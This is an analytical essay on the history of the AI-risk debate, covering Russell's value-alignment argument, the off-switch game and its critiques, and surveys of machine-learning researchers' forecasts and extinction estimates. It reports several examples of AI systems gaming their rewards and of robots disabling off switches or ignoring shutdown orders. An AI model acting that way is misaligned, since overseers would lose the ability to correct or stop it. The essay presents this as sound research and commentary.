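*The Economist*'s reviewer thought the implications of Bostrom's book "far-reaching enough to deserve hard thinking". Other readers scorned the debate around it, especially after Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk joined in. In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) called their warnings a "silly way of expressing anxiety" about technology and compared the belief in a coming superintelligence to religious superstition. He also argued that if cheap drones began killing people, it would hardly matter whether terrorists or an algorithm controlled them, so society should worry about the drones. But this assumes that people can identify the dangerous equipment in advance and keep it away from the software.

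Lanier's essay appeared on the website Edge, which invited other thinkers to respond. Russell's response, "Of Myths and Moonshine", opened with the history of nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity, dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction. Brooks had suggested that human-level AI might be centuries away, and Russell answered that the decisive idea can come within hours of an expert dismissing the possibility.

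Russell's comparison with Szilard's insight is good evidence against confidently denying that something is possible, but he chose a case in which the denier was wrong. Many experts who called something impossible were right, and people rarely retell those cases. The comparison also can't predict when AI researchers will have a similar insight. Russell's argument didn't depend on such a prediction, because he asked readers to accept only a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility" of danger and gave no date.

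The rest of Russell's essay did more to shape the research. He conceded that many arguments for danger were unconvincing, especially those that relied on Moore's law or on machines spontaneously becoming conscious and evil. He worried instead that a machine would be good at making decisions but have the wrong objective. If a system can adjust ten variables and its objective depends on only six, it will often push the other four to extreme values for even a tiny gain on the six. A car programmed only to minimise travel time, for example, would subject its passengers to any amount of discomfort to save a second. Russell called the task of avoiding such results the value alignment problem and said that researchers would have to solve it even for fairly unintelligent systems that work around people. He wanted AI researchers to treat it as part of their own subject, much as fusion researchers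 treat containment.

### The Puerto Rico letter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run non-profit concerned with existential risk, gathered researchers in Puerto Rico for a conference on the future of AI. Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) reports that Russell drafted the open letter that followed and was the first to sign it. The letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and stated, "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do." It did not warn of human extinction.

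The early signatories included people whom AI researchers could not easily dismiss as outsiders. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), named Dietterich (by then AAAI's president), Horvitz, all three founders of DeepMind, and Peter Norvig of Google, who co-wrote Russell's textbook. Bostrom and Yudkowsky signed too. Musk announced a $10 million donation for research grants in the letter's spirit four days after it came out, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons.

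Seniority and expertise continued to matter to readers. In 2021 a reviewer in Prospect saw "no particular reason" to believe Hawking or Musk, since neither was an expert in AI, but thought Russell trod "a careful path".

The letter eventually gathered 11,251 signatures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). That number shows broad support for the research, but it is much weaker evidence that the signatories expected a catastrophe, because anyone who wanted safer self-driving cars could sincerely sign.

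Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) set out the research in a paper with the same title. They began with unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and software errors, and turned to superhuman AI only in the second half. They explained the central difficulty with a robot vacuum cleaner. If its owner asks it to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump and clean up the same dirt. The owner should have asked for a clean floor. Any software engineer has met errors of this kind, and they don't involve hostility toward people.

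The paper also avoided the founders' mistake of naming a date. It argued that extra research is worthwhile if there is a "non-negligible probability" that AI will surpass people at most cognitive tasks "in the foreseeable future". It compared the cost to that of home insurance, which people buy even though their house will probably not burn down. Readers can accept this argument without believing any particular timeline, and no missed deadline can discredit it. But it also can't be tested against events, and it gives little idea of how much to spend. The insurance comparison also assumes that research done now would help with machines that do not yet exist.

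In 2015, AAAI's *AI Magazine* published the paper, a research agenda on keeping AI under control, and printed the open letter as a *Letter to the Editor*. Six years earlier, the society's panel had recommended reassuring the public.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng, by then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, disputed the assumption that early research would help. In a February 2015 interview, now available from Splinter as *The case against killer robots*, he compared efforts to prevent evil AI to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Overpopulation might be a pressing problem there in hundreds of years, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

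Ng gave reasons for his famous joke. He thought human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms". Translation programs had been trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime and still translated worse than people, so he inferred that people learn in some other way. He admitted that he did not know whether evil AI was hundreds or thousands of years off. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he repeated the comparison at a conference a year later, where he was much more concerned about employment.

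Ng's remark combines a forecast about pace with a judgement that nobody could do useful work on the problem yet. Russell answered the forecast with an analogy to an asteroid. If astronomers found one due to hit the Earth in 2069, he argued, people wouldn't wait until 2068 to start work, because they couldn't know how long a defence would take. He also thought the Mars comparison was false, since people were already putting huge resources into more capable AI. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they arrived.

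Those are good answers to the forecast in Ng's objection, but the asteroid comparison does not fully answer his judgement about usefulness. Engineers would know the asteroid's orbit and could estimate its mass, but researchers in 2015 did not know what a superhuman AI would look like. The best answer to that part of the objection was to do some of the work and let other scientists judge whether it was useful.

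Other critics still argued against the idea of a malevolent machine, which Russell had left out of his argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker complained that people "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Etzioni, who would later argue with Russell and Allan Dafoe in 2016 about the views of AI experts, compared people who worried about AI to weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. Russell pointed out that Wiener, Turing, Good and Minsky had all raised concerns, and that nobody calls a nuclear engineer a Luddite for wanting to control fission.

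Some resistance came from the One Hundred Year Study, which the 2009 panel had inspired. Its first major report stated that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell found no argument for this claim in the report, and he suspected that its authors were uniting to defend their field against what they saw as an attack.

### Problems for existing systems

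Dario Amodei and five other researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley released "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in June 2016. The paper defined its subject as accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design. The researchers thought they could discuss such accidents without invoking superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios tended to make the discussion vague.

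"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrated five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer, a side effect that its objective does not mention. If it were rewarded for seeing no mess, it might cover a mess so that it could no longer see it. People cannot check everything it does, so it needs to learn from limited supervision that it may throw away sweet wrappers but should keep stray phones. It has to try new ways of mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Habits it learned on a factory floor might be dangerous in an office.

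For each problem, the paper suggested experiments that a graduate student could run on the machine-learning systems of the day. This answered Ng's second objection more directly than any analogy, at least for problems that existing systems could already exhibit. The boat that circled in the lagoon for points soon became a real example of a system exploiting its reward. By 2017 a newcomer could come across the broader worry in a routine way. In *Truth in the 'Killer Robots' Angle?*, published in a professional society's newsletter, Rahtz (2017) described how two years around AI had turned his excitement into "a persistent sense of unease".

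### The off-switch game

One of the disputes, over whether AI systems would try to preserve themselves, could be stated mathematically. Yann LeCun, Facebook's director of AI research, had said that AI systems would have no instinct for self-preservation "unless we build these emotions into them". Russell thought that a machine would resist being switched off whatever its goal, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, uses a simple model to work out when each view is right.

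A robot aims to do what is best for a human, but only the human knows for certain what that is. The robot is considering an action that may be good or bad for the human. It can act at once, bypassing the human's off switch; switch itself off; or announce its plan and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot gives the action a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10.

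| What the robot does | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for the human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the bad action and allows the good one. The robot therefore does better by 4 if it leaves the switch alone, which is the expected loss that the human prevents (0.4 × 10).

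In general, if *U* is the action's value to the human, the robot's incentive to wait is E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0), where E means the expected value. The first term is what the robot can expect if somebody who knows *U* decides, and the second is the most it can expect if it decides alone. The difference is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Economists have a similar theorem, that free information cannot make a rational decision-maker worse off on average, and here the robot gets that information from the human's choice of whether to switch it off.

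The robot has a reason to wait only if it is uncertain about the action's value and believes the human's decision is informed. If it is sure that the action is worth +10, waiting gains it nothing, and even the slightest chance that the human will press the switch by mistake makes disabling the switch the better choice. If it treats the human's decision as a coin toss, waiting is worth 1, while acting at once is worth 2. LeCun was therefore wrong about this model, because a robot in it can have a reason to disable its off switch without any instinct for survival. Experiments are needed to find out whether real systems behave like the model.

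People also make mistakes. If the human in the example chooses wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, so the robot should wait as long as *e* is below 0.4. If the robot is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, the limit falls to 0.05. When the stakes are equal, the human's probability of error has to be lower than the robot's estimate of the probability that its plan is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has information about what it should do that the toddler lacks, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler a big red off switch.

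Designers can't make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then keep asking for help or choose badly. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty made the robot less useful, and more so when it had more actions to choose from.

### Where the result fails

The theorem assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows, that waiting has no downside, that the game happens only once, and that the robot can learn more only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself. Wängberg and colleagues considered the original paper's assumptions about belief and human error "typically not realistic", so they extended the result to any pattern of either in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch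 Game* (2017).

The assumption about knowledge matters most for the machines that worried Bostrom, which would know far more than their owners. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell also co-authored, drops that assumption. In one of its examples, a human wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only her AI assistant knows whether the deletion program is the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely.

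| Value of running the program | Legacy program | Modern program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human's best policy is to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, which yields 1 on average. If the assistant runs legacy programs without asking and waits only with modern ones, the average rises to 1.75. So even a perfectly rational human is sometimes better off when the assistant acts without asking her. An assistant that knows everything the human knows never needs to wait. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the human more information made the assistant defer to her less often.

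### What the acceptable version left out

A more serious objection is that the game gives the robot the right goal, the human's benefit, and makes it unsure only about the details. The people who first worried about AI feared that engineers would get the goal wrong, which is why an off switch would be needed. In a 2015 paper that predates the game, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues asked how to make an AI "corrigible", meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down even if its makers had made a mistake.

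Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), which MIRI supported, reintroduced the possibility that a robot is built with a mistaken account of what people value. In his example, there is a 10 per cent chance that this account contains a sign error. In half of those cases, 5 per cent of the total, the error makes a disastrous action look excellent. The human orders a shutdown, but the robot is sure that it knows better and carries on, causing a loss of 50. This possibility takes 2.5 off the expected value of a game in which the human can never gain more than 2, so she would have been better off without the robot. If the robot had to obey the shutdown order, she could expect to gain 0.9. Even then, a faulty robot would have a reason to avoid any situation in which she could give the order.

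Carey pointed out that a shutdown button is for "the event that all other assurances failed". A proof that assumes the robot's model of human values is correct therefore does not cover the case where people most need the button.

The same complaint applies to much of the work that made alignment respectable. Errors in a robot vacuum cleaner's instructions are a real problem, but engineers can watch the robot and correct them. Yudkowsky and Bostrom worried about systems that might understand the correction and prevent it. If researchers are rewarded for working on problems they can test on today's systems, they could make steady progress on errors that are easy to correct while neglecting those that a system might stop people from correcting, and newcomers might never learn that the two differ.

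I find the objection fair as a criticism of what the early results covered, but less persuasive as a verdict on the strategy.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed errors in the robot's model as a subject for future work. Carey could find the gap in a few pages because they had stated their assumptions exactly. Nobody could have checked a general warning about machines taking over in the same way. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) found that Russell's *Human Compatible* kept all the "weird superintelligence parts" but "somehow" made them sound normal.

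Alignment is now an ordinary research subject. The largest AI companies employ teams to work on it, and AAAI's annual conference has a special track for it. Theorists are still working on the off-switch problem. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, for an agent that maximises a single stream of reward, no choice of reward ensures that it meets all five corrigibility conditions drawn from the 2015 paper in every situation where it can shut down and can tamper with that reward.

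Value alignment became an accepted research subject, but developers did not adopt Russell's remedy. He wanted them to build machines that are uncertain about what people want instead of machines that pursue fixed objectives. In August 2026 a writer for Air Mail described this as a fairly straightforward change that Russell had been urging for years, and added that "no one much listened".

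## What machine-learning researchers believe and what persuades them

Both sides of the dispute over AI risk cite AI researchers' opinions as evidence. People who worry about the risk also try to change those opinions, because researchers would do most of the work on alignment. Most AI researchers now specialise in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

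### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni published "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity" in *MIT Technology Review*. He had asked the Fellows of AAAI, whom the society elects for distinguished work, when people would achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Eighty of the 193 Fellows replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent more than 25 years, and 25 per cent "never". Etzioni combined the last two groups and reported that 92.5 per cent thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

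Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in the same magazine that November with "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that he had asked when respondents expected superintelligence but reported the answers as opinions about whether it was a threat. A Fellow who expected superintelligence in 30 years and feared it would have chosen "more than 25 years". Vincent Müller and Bostrom had asked about the threat in an earlier survey, where more than half of respondents saw at least a 15 per cent chance that the effects of human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad.

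Etzioni had some reason to criticise Müller and Bostrom's sample, since part of it came from conferences on AGI and the philosophy of AI. But his own poll did not support his title, because only the Fellows who answered "never" had ruled out the danger, and they were a quarter of those who replied. The poll was decent evidence that senior researchers doubted claims about the pace of AI progress, but Etzioni used it to argue against claims about the risk.

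### Four surveys of conference authors

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who had found the error in Armstrong and Sotala's data, has led four surveys that ask about both the timing of AI progress and its dangers. The first two went to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the best-known machine-learning conferences. The surveys from 2023 onward went to people who had published at any of six leading venues. Only the fourth survey had a long delay between the answers and the results. Researchers answered it in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

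| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Even chance of machines beating people at every task | Even chance that all occupations can be automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The earlier dates are for "high-level machine intelligence", which is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to judge whether this would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it, and ignore jobs such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

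Each of these dates is the year in which the researchers' average probability reaches 50 per cent, though it is easy to misread as the year by which half of them expect such machines. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that each researcher in 2023 gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, then averaged all the curves to find the date. If three researchers put the chance by 2047 at 90, 50 and 10 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, although two of them strongly disagree. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both involve judgement calls.

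Between 2016 and December 2024, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. The passage of time accounts for eight of those 27 years, and researchers changed their minds about the other 19. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists a "moving horizon" among the weaknesses of expert surveys. The term refers to a preference for dates 15 to 25 years ahead, which Armstrong and Sotala had reported. The latest answer falls in that range, but earlier answers were much further away, so this preference does not explain the series.

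Nearly all of the revision came after 2022. Baobao Zhang and Dafoe, who had worked on the 2016 survey, questioned conference authors again with other colleagues in 2019 and got a median of 2060, close to the answers in 2016 and 2022. In the year after the 2022 survey, when companies released ChatGPT and GPT-4, the estimate moved by 13 years. Researchers were right to respond to new evidence, but a revision that large means that few of them had expected it.

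Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less than the general forecast. Grace and colleagues asked about the same 32 narrower tasks in 2022 and 2023, and the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, with 11 of them moving later. So respondents can't have reached their general forecast simply by adding up the remaining tasks, and some of its 13-year shift may reflect a change of mood.

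### Two dates for what looks like one event

Grace and colleagues asked some of the 2023 respondents about tasks and others about occupations. The 1,714 people who answered about tasks gave 2047 as the date when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 774 who answered about occupations gave 2116 for "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

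Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent necessarily gave contradictory answers. But the groups came from the same population, and 69 years is far too large a gap to attribute to which people got which question. If the two questions describe the same event, this is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by how a question is asked.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several differences that might matter. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon's whole job may make automation seem harder than thinking about "tasks" does. Some respondents may have pictured physical work only when they read about occupations, or estimated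 when employers would adopt the machines, despite being told not to. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, took the two dates at face value and asked whether researchers really expected machines that could do everything better than people to go unused for generations. It seems more likely that many respondents had never compared the two ideas. Grace and colleagues say they also find the gap surprising.

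A smaller change of wording also has a large effect. Half of the respondents chose a year for a given probability, such as 50 per cent, and the other half gave a probability for a fixed period, such as the next 20 years. The first group's answers implied an even chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, and the second group's implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues gave the two results equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate, so the headline date of 2047 is partly a compromise between them.

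Still, both methods gave a shorter wait than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years. The forecast date for occupations also moved earlier, by 48 years in 2023 and by another 18 in the following survey. Repeating a question in the same words is much more useful for measuring changes in opinion than for predicting when machines will arrive.

Some researchers say that AGI already exists when it is defined less strictly. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews, in which 22.3 per cent of 103 published AI researchers said so. Cybernews had defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is much less demanding than beating people at every task. The sample is too small to draw much from about the profession, and the result can't be compared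 with the date of 2042 because the two refer to different events.

### What researchers say about extinction

In 2023 each respondent answered one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| Cause and period | Number who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
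| Human inability to control future advanced AI, at any time | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities. Another inconsistency is that the estimates were higher for a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI than for one caused by AI in any way, even though the second category includes the first. This may be because naming a cause makes an outcome easier to imagine. The differences are modest compared with the range of individual opinion, but people who quote "10 per cent" and people who quote "5 per cent" may be using different rows.

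In the December 2024 survey, the median answer to the general question rose from 5 to 10 per cent, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. The median can overstate a change in concern because people usually answer such questions in round numbers, so it can jump from 5 to 10 when a few more respondents choose 10. According to Portfolio, it is more informative that 51 per cent of respondents across all three versions gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

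Despite these estimates, researchers are more often concerned about other risks from AI than about extinction. Asked which scenarios for the next 30 years deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, 83 per cent chose the spread of false information and 46 per cent chose a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate survey, more than 4,000 AI researchers described their main concern in their own words, and only 3 per cent named existential risk. A person can consistently give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still be more concerned about something that is already happening. Campaigners who cite only the extinction estimates and sceptics who cite only the answers about concern both leave out relevant evidence.

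In 2023 Grace and colleagues also showed researchers a summary of Russell's argument about machines with the wrong objective. Of those who read it, 54 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today. Russell had evidently had more success in making alignment a respectable subject than in persuading researchers to start work on it early. Andrew Ng could have agreed that the problem was important and still not thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

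More researchers support safety research in general. Around 70 per cent of respondents in the last two AI Impacts surveys wanted society to give it more priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reported much the same among 524 researchers surveyed in 2019. Most of them also wanted machine-learning institutions to review work for possible harms before publication.

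Researchers are divided on how fast they want AI to progress. Asked in December 2024 what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose faster progress, 34 per cent chose slower progress, and 29 per cent chose the current pace.

Researchers are divided on the intelligence explosion. In surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave about even odds that the argument for one was broadly correct. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from universities and the main AI companies, who were still divided over whether one could happen, when, and how dangerous it would be.

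### Who replies, and what their guesses are worth

Critics of these surveys usually object that worried people are more likely to respond. In 2023, 85 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not reply. If all of them would have put the chance of extinction at zero, the share of all researchers giving at least a 10 per cent chance would fall from between 41 and 51 per cent to about 7 per cent. Such unanimity is very unlikely, but the response rate alone does not rule it out.

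Grace answered the complaint at length in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation did not mention risk and described the subject as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts offered respondents $50 each to attract people with no special interest in the topic. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 per cent reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, is the version of the 2023 results later published in a journal. It reports that most groups responded at similar rates. One exception was people who had taken their first degree in Asia. They replied less often but expected advanced machines sooner and gave higher estimates of the risk, so their under-representation made the results look less alarming.

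Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which at most meant that the subject had come up in conversation a few times. Their median was also 5 per cent, and they had little reason to take part in order to raise an alarm. They may still differ from people who ignored the e-mail, so the comparison doesn't rule out every bias, but it makes it hard to attribute the median to activists.

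Estimates were much higher in a sample that really did select itself. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly reworded AI Impacts question to people who had come to an event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent among the researchers in 2023. The audience were members of the public and answered more than two years later, so the gap has several causes. But it gives some idea of the results to expect from a survey full of worried volunteers.

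The response rate has since fallen to 10 per cent. Grace and her colleagues suspect that the most recent survey also underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey. If they are right, the survey can't easily settle a dispute about what the best-informed people think, because it now reaches fewer of them.

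Another objection is that AI researchers know how to build AI systems but have no particular skill at forecasting them. Grace and colleagues largely accept this objection. They cite research in which experts in other fields forecast badly, and they treat the framing effects in their own data as evidence against the accuracy of any one number. They also note that the respondents disagree so widely that most must be far from the truth. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI specifically, so there is no way to check these experts' calibration.

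One of Grace's two replies is that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and the stated guesses of many informed people are better than the unstated guesses of a few officials. That is a reason to read the surveys, but a median of 10 per cent is still not a measurement of the risk.

The better reply is that the surveys refute a claim critics have often made, that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The public would have good reason to feel reassured if that were true. But surveys measure researchers' opinions directly, so these results refute the claim even if every respondent forecasts badly. They do not refute a sceptic who argues from evidence about the technology.

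### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

Experts who disagree tend to suspect each other of ignorance. Field (2025) tested part of that suspicion in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by asking 111 people how well they knew certain ideas in machine learning and AI safety. About two thirds were academic researchers, 16 per cent worked in industry, and 9 per cent worked on safety. Most came from a list of NeurIPS authors, but Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and fellows of the Cambridge safety programme to which Field belonged. About one in ten replied.

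Many respondents to Field's survey were unfamiliar with terms used in AI safety. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name. That share was 58 per cent for scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems that become more capable than their supervisors) and 63 per cent for instrumental convergence (Omohundro and Bostrom's claim that almost any goal would lead a machine to protect itself). Field writes in the abstract that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that this is the share who knew it at least "a fair amount".

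People who knew these ideas were more concerned. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of the rest. The more familiar people were with instrumental convergence, the less they tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Field infers that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

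The evidence for that is weak. A correlation of −0.23 means familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in agreement. Only about 26 people were familiar with scalable oversight, so the 15 per cent of them who trusted the off switch were about four people.

The causation could also run the other way. Someone who already fears AI has a reason to read about instrumental convergence, and someone who finds the fear silly probably won't bother. Safety researchers are an extreme case, because their job requires them to know the terms and many took it because they were worried. Their agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics. With answers that different, a group of about ten safety researchers could produce much of a weak correlation.

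In Field's data, the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about standard machine-learning methods, so a sceptic could claim that people fear AI because they do not understand how it works. The data support this claim and the opposite one, that people are unconcerned because they lack knowledge, equally well. Anyone who rejects the first should reject the second for the same reason.

Unfamiliarity with the vocabulary did not stop people from accepting the general concern. Of all respondents, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 51 per cent expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge in sufficiently advanced systems. But 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both this and the first statement. They may have thought that the risks deserve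 attention but receive too much of it.

### Interviews and readings

In early 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of them authors at NeurIPS or ICML. Gates presented the standard arguments for existential risk and asked for their reactions. Five to six months later, 51 per cent of those who replied to a follow-up said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work.

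The 51 per cent is a weak measure of persuasion, though an hour of conversation with a sympathetic listener may well be a good way to interest a researcher in the subject. Gates both held the interviews and asked about their effect, so politeness would favour a yes. Researchers could also have reported a lasting effect because they had become more convinced that the arguments fail. There was no comparison group of researchers who had talked to Gates about something else, so nobody knows how many would have changed their views during those months anyway.

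The interviews help explain what sceptics think. Field later took transcripts of 42 of them, used a language model to extract the main objections, and turned the most common ones into survey statements. These include the claims that AGI is too far away to worry about, that future systems will be tools without goals of their own, and that people can always turn them off. The off-switch game had addressed the last claim about five years before the interviews, but the researchers who made it may not have known about that result.

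Later in 2022 Gates and the machine-learning researcher Collin Burns ran a pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* They asked 28 conference authors to rate written and recorded introductory pieces by how much they liked, agreed with, and learned from them. Jacob Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI* came first, followed by Gates's talk about the interviews and Samuel Bowman's appeal to his fellow language researchers. These ranked above John Schulman's list of common objections and Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine". Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard was near the bottom, and Joseph Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last.

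On the whole, the researchers preferred technical pieces that other machine-learning researchers had written for them. They complained that the less popular pieces were too philosophical or speculative and offered too little evidence. Steinhardt's essays deal with this difference in taste. He contrasts an engineering approach of starting from problems in existing systems and asking which will get worse with a philosophical approach of reasoning about very advanced systems and accepting thought experiments that no current system fits. He is a machine-learning researcher who takes both approaches seriously, which may have helped him with this audience.

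Twenty-eight people are enough to show that a piece irritates many of its readers, but too few to rank pieces with similar ratings. The pieces also differed in length, author, format and subject, so the ratings cannot separate the effect of a technical style from the effect of a familiar name. One of the organisers had made one of the most popular pieces.

A more serious problem is that the favourites were also among the least direct about catastrophe. Steinhardt argues mainly that larger systems can behave in unexpected ways, and Gates's talk reports what other researchers think, while Carlsmith argues step by step that AI might permanently disempower humanity. Readers may have preferred the pieces that asked them to accept less. If so, an organiser who chose readings by the ranking would please more people but convince fewer of the claim that mattered to him. The ranking could still be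 useful if researchers who enjoy a mild introduction go on to read a stronger one. That is plausible, but the pilot could not test it because it measured whether readers approved of a text, not what they believed afterwards.

Field's survey included a partial replication that did measure beliefs. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, read a short passage chosen at random, and rated the statements again. The passage came from Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", a warning about several technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast *Situational Awareness*, or a *Wired* article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but Field could not distinguish any effect from chance.

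The experiment was too small for its null result to be strong evidence that readings have no effect. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, so each passage had about 22 readers. If their opinions varied as much as they had at the start, a comparison of two passages would reliably detect only differences of at least about one point on the five-point scale, which is more than anyone should expect from five minutes of reading. Field suggests that people have settled worldviews and resist changing them, but the readings may instead have caused changes too small for the experiment to detect.

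The written comments are more useful to someone trying to persuade researchers. One reader complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another compared a passage projecting growth in computing power to Kurzweil's books, in which he expected human-level intelligence once a chip had as many transistors as a brain has neurons. A third wrote that the passage's author had extrapolated "naively from a graph" and that trends cannot predict the future. Plainer prose might have satisfied the first reader, but the other two wanted a reason to think that the trend would continue and that computing power was related to intelligence.

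## The tournament that set experts beside superforecasters

The AI authors who were surveyed had no record as forecasters and spent a few minutes on their answers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score predictions, ran a more demanding exercise called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It lasted from June to October and brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people selected for their measured accuracy on short-range forecasting questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of superforecasters, helped run it.

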